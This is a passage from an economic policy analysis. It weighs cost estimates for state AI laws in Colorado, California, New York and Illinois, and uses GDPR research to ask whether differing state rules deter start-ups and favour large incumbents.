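| Venture capital grows 17% less | 328 | $61 million | $100 million |
| Venture capital grows 39.6% less | 764 | $143 million | $233 million |
| The whole technology sector adds about 40% less to growth | 30,359 | $5.5 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Production costs rise 1% in six industries that use AI | about 40,000 | over $4 billion | nearly $7 billion |
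| Spending on human-resources technology rises 10% | 1,480 | $171 million | – |

Reports of the study give different figures because they quote different runs. A business opinion piece, The Colorado Sun's *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), uses the technology-sector run, with 30,000 lost jobs and $5.5 billion in lost GDP. Crenshaw and Richards use the run on six industries (finance, housing, healthcare, education, insurance and legal services), with 40,000 lost jobs and $7 billion in lost output. Output is larger than GDP because it includes sales between businesses. The six-industry run has more lost jobs but a smaller loss of GDP than the technology-sector run.

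Neither headline number is based on what the Act would cost a firm. The technology-sector estimate starts with a study which found that the average venture capital deal in the European Union raised 39.6% less after the EU's 2018 privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Young and colleagues first apply that percentage to the growth of Colorado's venture capital and get 764 lost jobs. They then apply roughly the same percentage to the contribution of the entire technology sector, a fifth of the state's economy, and get 30,359. They call the smaller investment loss "just the tip of the iceberg", but they give no evidence that when venture deals shrink, the growth of the whole sector falls by the same percentage.

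In the run on six industries, Young and colleagues simply chose the 1% figure. They say that data were limited and that they wanted to show that even a minimal burden could do serious damage, and they call the assumption "highly conservative". I doubt this description is accurate, because 1% of all production costs is a lot of money.

A hospital that spends $1 billion a year would have to spend $10 million of it on complying with the Act. That would pay for 250 compliance projects at California's official first-year price of about $40,000 each. Young and colleagues also apply the increase to each industry as a whole, including small firms that are exempt.

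Crenshaw and Richards used a REMI model to extend the Colorado results to the whole country. In one version, small businesses' AI investment slows by 0.17% and the country loses 92,000 jobs. They do not explain how they derived the 0.17%. In the other, a 1% fall in productivity leads to the loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030. They write that the Common Sense Institute "projects" this fall as a result of Colorado's law, but it did not. Young and colleagues took the 1% from The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank that had estimated a $38 billion loss from similar rules there, and modelled the effects of the same fall in Colorado. They say plainly that the Florida figure rests on an assumption, so the national figure of 713,000 jobs does as well.

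Colorado legislators delayed the Act from February to June 2026 and then replaced it with SB 26-189 before it took effect, so no one can check the forecast against events. The forecast is still useful for estimating how sensitive the state's economy might be to a given rise in costs. Of the six industries, healthcare would lose the most jobs, about 13,300. But the forecast doesn't establish that the Act would have caused such a rise, or what the replacement will cost.

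### Worry and spending

Crenshaw and Richards report that 65% of small businesses surveyed are concerned about rising litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. A third said they would scale down their use of AI if they had to comply with rules like those of Colorado and California, and another fifth said they would be less likely to use it at all. The article doesn't give the sample size or the wording of the questions. The wording matters because mentioning lawsuits and conflicting laws in a question makes a worried answer more likely.

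The 65% figure measures concern, and a business can worry about a law that exempts it. The answers about cutting back are predictions about a hypothetical situation. None of these results measures how many firms have paid a lawyer, bought an audit or dropped a product because of a state AI law, or how much they spent. The survey is still reasonable evidence that the patchwork bothers business owners, which could itself discourage some of them from using AI.

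### What the estimates leave out

Most of these estimates omit the rules' possible benefits to consumers. Young and colleagues say that they generally leave out consumer effects. California's agency claims $282 billion in benefits over ten years against $4.8 billion in costs, but the only benefit it quantifies is reduced cybercrime. It puts no dollar value on fairer or more transparent automated decisions, so its figures cannot show whether the AI part of the package is worth its cost.

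The cybercrime figure is also doubtful. The California Department of Finance (2024) put the expected savings at an average of $18.6 billion a year. Genest and Williams found that Behnke and colleagues had calculated past growth in cybercrime losses with a simple average and then compounded it. For example, a loss that grows fivefold in eight years has grown by about 22% a year, but dividing the 400% increase by eight gives 50%. With the correct method, projected business losses in 2036 fell from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion. The final official estimate of benefits still rises from $1 billion in 2028 to $111 billion in 2037, or about 69% a year, so the agency does not seem to have fixed the problem.

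Overlap between states matters more for Kolas's argument, because the cost of a patchwork is what each additional law adds for a firm that already complies with one. None of these estimates measures that for AI. Behnke and colleagues acknowledged that firms covered by the GDPR or Colorado's privacy law already face largely similar requirements for risk assessments, but they made no deduction for this. California's final rules let a business reuse an assessment it prepared for another state's law if it adds whatever is missing, and the agency's example draws on Colorado's privacy rules. Adding up the full compliance cost of each state's law would therefore count much of the same work more than once.

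The overlap is only partial, however. Fortune's example is a hiring tool that must satisfy California's record-keeping and bias-testing rules, Colorado's impact assessments and New York City's independent audits. An independent audit costs money even if the company has already tested the tool itself. The example describes Colorado's law before its 2026 replacement, but the general point is sound.

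Technology may also lower compliance costs. The official estimates of compliance hours assume that people do the work, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that better AI will make some compliance tasks cheaper. Lawmakers could even delay a rule until AI can do most of the compliance work. This would help small firms in particular, though the same paper says regulation can remain costly after much of the paperwork is automated.

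A single federal rule would also impose costs. ITIF estimated in a separate report that a national privacy law as strict as California's or Europe's would cost $122 billion a year, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *ITIF warns in research report*. That is more than the $98 billion to $112 billion in out-of-state costs that ITIF attributes to the patchwork, and about half of the $239 billion total. The savings from preemption therefore depend heavily on what the federal law requires. A strict federal AI law could raise costs for a small firm that sells only in states with no AI rules.

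## Do differing state rules deter innovation and favour large incumbents?

State rules can deter innovation and favour large incumbents, but much depends on which firms a law exempts. Fixed compliance costs weigh more on small firms, though the three state laws on frontier models largely avoid this problem by exempting small firms. Economists have good evidence from Europe that strict regulation can deter start-ups, but much less evidence about the cost of differences between jurisdictions.

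### How a law can favour large firms

Suppose, for illustration, that a state law costs every company $50,000 a year. That is 10% of revenue for a start-up earning $500,000 and 0.001% for an incumbent earning $5 billion. The start-up may have to hire one person fewer, while the incumbent will hardly notice. If a second state's slightly different law adds $10,000 of work, the start-up's burden rises to 12% and the incumbent's barely changes. Only the extra $10,000 is a cost of the patchwork, since both companies would pay the first $50,000 even under a single law.

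Now suppose the first state exempts firms with revenue below $1 million.

| Firm's yearly revenue | Burden if the law covers everyone | Burden with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 10% | 0% |
| $1.25 million | 4% | 4% |
| $5 billion | 0.001% | 0.001% |

The exemption reverses the result because only the incumbent pays, although 0.001% is a very small burden. The burden is now heaviest for a company that has just outgrown the exemption, so a founder close to the exemption's limit might reasonably put off growing.

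A company that sells nationwide may find it cheaper to follow the strictest state's rule everywhere than to build a product for each state. Levine (2025), in *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, published by Cato, calls this the "Sacramento Effect" when the rule is California's, after the "Brussels Effect", the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. Levine worries that suppliers will tailor products to the largest states and neglect the rest. But a firm that follows one rule everywhere avoids most of the patchwork, so its remaining complaint is that the rule is too strict. The effect is also incomplete. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, notes that multinationals often apply European privacy protections worldwide, yet US-based websites still track people much more heavily.

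Uncertainty can hurt a company before it spends anything on compliance. An investor who can't tell whether a hiring tool will be legal in two years may delay funding it, and a start-up usually has less cash than an incumbent to survive the delay.

Some companies will leave a state instead. A start-up that expects $30,000 a year from customers in a small state won't spend $50,000 to keep them, but an incumbent with $3 million of sales there will, and it may then pick up the start-up's customers. By contrast, an outright ban shuts out large and small AI companies alike, so Nevada's ban on AI mental healthcare is most likely to benefit human therapists.

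### Whom the frontier-model laws exempt

State frontier-model laws reserve their heaviest duties for large developers. This fits poorly with the claim in a Fortune opinion piece that state legislators set out to restrain Big Tech and instead "built a moat around incumbents". California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. New York and Illinois use essentially the same two thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

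| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Usual deadline to report a serious safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028, large developers only |

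In California and New York, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold still has to report serious safety incidents and publish a short report on each new model, with facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also publish and follow a detailed safety framework. Every three months, it normally sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. New York also charges large developers for the running costs of its new oversight office. As Davis Wright Tremaine points out, companies that only use, host or build applications on someone else's model are not frontier developers under the New York law. The start-up in the example would therefore have no direct obligations.

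The thresholds partly reflect bargaining. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped independent audits to address opponents' concerns. The American Consumer Institute put New York's RAISE Act on its list of the ten worst policies before the March 2026 amendments brought the act into line with California's law. But even the original act applied only above a $100 million threshold for computing costs, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, so it was never aimed at ordinary start-ups.

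Some costs could still reach smaller firms. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most developers below the revenue threshold would then face only the lighter duties, but a start-up controlled by a large company would count as large. SB 53 is also unclear about a start-up that fine-tunes another company's model. It counts computing for "the original training run" together with later modifications, and the start-up might have to pay a lawyer to find out whether the original developer's computing counts towards its own total. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* also reports a concern that companies will stay just below a threshold to avoid the duties above it.

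Large developers may also pass duties on to business customers. Airia, a software vendor with an interest in selling compliance tools, expects the Illinois requirements to "flow downstream through contracts and procurement". That is plausible, though a contract clause should cost much less than an audit. Audits could also cause delays if few firms are qualified to do them. The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork* warned that the audits in New York's original bill could create bottlenecks for developers of all sizes. New York dropped the audits, so the warning now applies mainly to Illinois.

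Laws on how companies use AI, in hiring or lending for example, pose a greater risk to small firms. In its *State Policy Update*, Engine objected that, despite a partial exemption, most AI start-ups would probably face many of the same duties as incumbents under Colorado's 2024 act. It also expected start-ups to prepare "different but substantively similar documentation" for each state that followed Colorado. The $10,000 in the example represents this kind of cost, and this part of Kolas's argument fits the laws best. In *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork*, Engine similarly complains that California's automated-decision rules cover many services that start-ups build. Because of their size thresholds, though, those rules matter mainly to start-ups that are already growing quickly.

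### What happened under Europe's privacy law

The strongest evidence that regulation deters start-ups comes from the GDPR, which the EU adopted in April 2016 and began enforcing in May 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue. Most studies compare the change in Europe with the change somewhere else over the same period. If deals fell by 10% in Europe and rose by 10% in the United States, researchers using this method would attribute the whole gap to the law. This is valid only if both places would have followed the same trend without the law.

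Jia, Jin and Wagman applied the method to venture capital deals from January 2014 to April 2019. EU ventures made 26.1% fewer deals a month relative to American ones, according to a summary by INFORMS (2021), a professional association whose journal published the study. The fall was 30.3% for ventures up to three years old. Deals for consumer businesses dropped after the EU adopted the law but before enforcement began, which fits the idea that investors react to legal risk in advance.

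A later study, NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), covered 97,717 deals and separated investors by origin. US-led deals in EU ventures fell by 21% relative to US deals, and the money invested fell by 13%. The decline among US investors eased over time, and the researchers found no statistically significant decline among EU investors. One explanation is that local investors understood the rules better. Two of the researchers, Wagman and Jia, acknowledge support from the Data Catalyst Institute.

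*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of that study, also compares how far industries that depend heavily on data fell behind other industries in Europe and in the United States. This removes the effect of shocks that hit all European industries equally, such as a general slowdown. Financing rounds with US investors and no EU investors still fell by 19.2%. The result is narrower than the earlier one, but the design makes it more convincing.

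The effect on apps was larger. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR and find that the entry of new apps fell by half. The number of new apps that became successful also fell, by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, so the lost apps were probably not all junk.

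The evidence on incumbents is more mixed. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after enforcement of the EU's privacy law began, websites' use of these vendors fell by 15% for EU visitors. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration rose by 17%, and Facebook and Google gained share. This is very close to what Kolas predicts, since the law strengthened two of the companies it was supposed to restrain. But by the end of 2018 the overall increase in concentration had disappeared, and only advertising vendors remained more concentrated.

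Studies of profits find a similar disadvantage for small firms. Chen, Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, compared companies with more and less exposure to European markets. Technology firms' profits fell by 2.1% but their sales did not, and smaller companies bore most of the burden. The 8% fall in profits that commentators sometimes quote comes from the paper's 2022 working version and covers all exposed firms, not just technology firms. Koski and Valmari, in *Short-term Impacts of the GDPR on Firm Performance*, likewise found that small and medium-sized firms that rely on data did worst.

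Innovation is harder to measure than profit. Chen and colleagues found that patenting sped up in technologies related to the GDPR, so the law may have redirected some research as well as discouraged some. Johnson (2023) reviews the literature in *Economic research on privacy regulation* and concludes that the GDPR hurt competition, but he calls the evidence on innovation "more mixed". He also warns that good comparison groups are scarce, because the law binds foreign companies that target Europeans and many firms adopted its protections worldwide.

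A bigger problem with using these studies to support Kolas is that the GDPR is one law for the whole EU, meant to harmonise national rules. The studies therefore measure the cost of a strict law, not the cost of differences between laws. The size of the effects is also a poor guide to state AI laws, most of which are much narrower than the GDPR.

Two findings do bear on differences between jurisdictions. National regulators enforce the GDPR with varying strictness, and Jia and his co-authors suggest that the resulting uncertainty may have deterred investors. Johnson also cites a 2023 study by Ferracane and colleagues on the EU's recognition of other countries' privacy protections as adequate, which makes it easier to transfer data to them. Digital trade was 6% to 14% higher with that recognition, though the result depends on the EU's decisions about the United States in 2000 and 2016. This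 gives some support to the view that legal obstacles at a border cost money, and suggests that states could reduce the cost by accepting each other's paperwork, as California already does to some extent with risk assessments.

### Evidence from the United States

Researchers have had little time to measure the effects of the state AI laws that worry Kolas most. Colorado replaced its broad act before it took effect, and the New York and Illinois frontier laws start in January 2027.

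Levine argues in his paper for Cato that laws have opportunity costs. In the short run, firms and governments spend money on a law and give up output. In the long run, some products are also never built. He is right that a count of compliance hours leaves out these products, but he doesn't estimate how many products state laws have prevented.

For evidence, Levine compares the United States with Europe. The seven largest American technology firms are worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the EU, and American start-ups received 165% more venture capital in 2023. He calls the EU's approach to regulation "a key culprit". Regulation may well have contributed, but the comparison can't separate its effect from those of Europe's smaller capital markets and many languages. American venture funds also raised far more money than European ones for years before the GDPR came into force.

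Reports of companies that dropped a product or left a state would be more direct evidence. Levine says that the EU's AI Act is already discouraging leading developers from launching products in Europe, but he doesn't name a company that has left an American state. He mentions dozens of small businesses and start-ups that wrote to Colorado's leaders about the 2024 act. Their letter deserves some weight because they know their own costs, but a warning sent during a political fight is weaker evidence than a company actually closing an office.

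Even a confirmed withdrawal would not prove that state rules caused it, since a company with a failing product has a reason to blame regulators. The clearest cases would probably come from the bans on therapy chatbots, but legislators wanted those products withdrawn, so the dispute would be about whether patients are better off without them.

### The investment boom

State laws don't seem to have scared investors away from American AI. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on national AI policy, cites Stanford University's figure of $285.9 billion in private US investment in 2025. States passed well over 100 AI laws that year. This is strong evidence against any claim that state laws are crushing the industry as a whole.

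The investment total is much weaker evidence against Kolas's narrower claim about small firms. It doesn't show how much investors would have spent without the laws, and a loss of a few percent would be hard to detect during a boom. It also doesn't show who received the money. If most of it went to a few frontier developers, start-ups that make hiring or health software could have had a bad year even though total investment reached a record.

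A better test would compare funding for start-ups in a newly regulated use of AI with funding for similar start-ups in an unregulated one, before and after the law. Comparing start-ups by home state would not work well, because a state's law also applies to out-of-state companies that sell there.

### Why large firms want preemption

Large AI companies have lobbied for preemption, which suggests that they don't expect to profit from state laws overall. In the example with no exemption, the incumbent would save $50,000 a year if Congress displaced the state law, so it would defend the law only if it expected weaker competition to be worth more than that. But the lobbying doesn't refute the claim that small firms suffer more, because a rule can cost a large company money and still hurt its smaller rivals more.

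Large companies may also expect to get a federal law that suits them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that in 2023 OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models, which could have disadvantaged later entrants. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, has argued that small entities can build models as capable and risky as those of large developers. That may be true, but it is also an argument against the exemptions that protect small competitors.

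The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has its own interests as an investor in start-ups, complained in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that many state bills, such as proposals in California and New York, burden small developers with no ties to those states. For frontier models, the thresholds that both states enacted resolve most of that complaint.

### Could rules raise trust?

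Clear rules might help start-ups by making customers more willing to buy from companies they don't know. California's legislature wrote into SB 53 that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", but cited no measurement. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than more detailed rules can.

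Greater trust under the GDPR might have led people to use the internet more, but the evidence is not encouraging. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) compared EU and non-EU visitors to the same 1,104 websites. After France's regulator fined Google in January 2019, EU traffic fell by a further 5.1% relative to non-EU traffic. The fine may not have caused this, because European traffic was already declining and France showed no extra drop. Still, the result gives no sign that visible enforcement drew people back.

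Janßen and colleagues estimate that the GDPR reduces total app use by about a third in the long run, mainly because people have fewer good apps to choose from. AI rules could have a different effect. A hospital that hesitates to buy a diagnostic tool from an unknown start-up might buy it after an independent audit, so a rule requiring audits, even a costly one, could help the start-up more than the incumbent the hospital already trusts.
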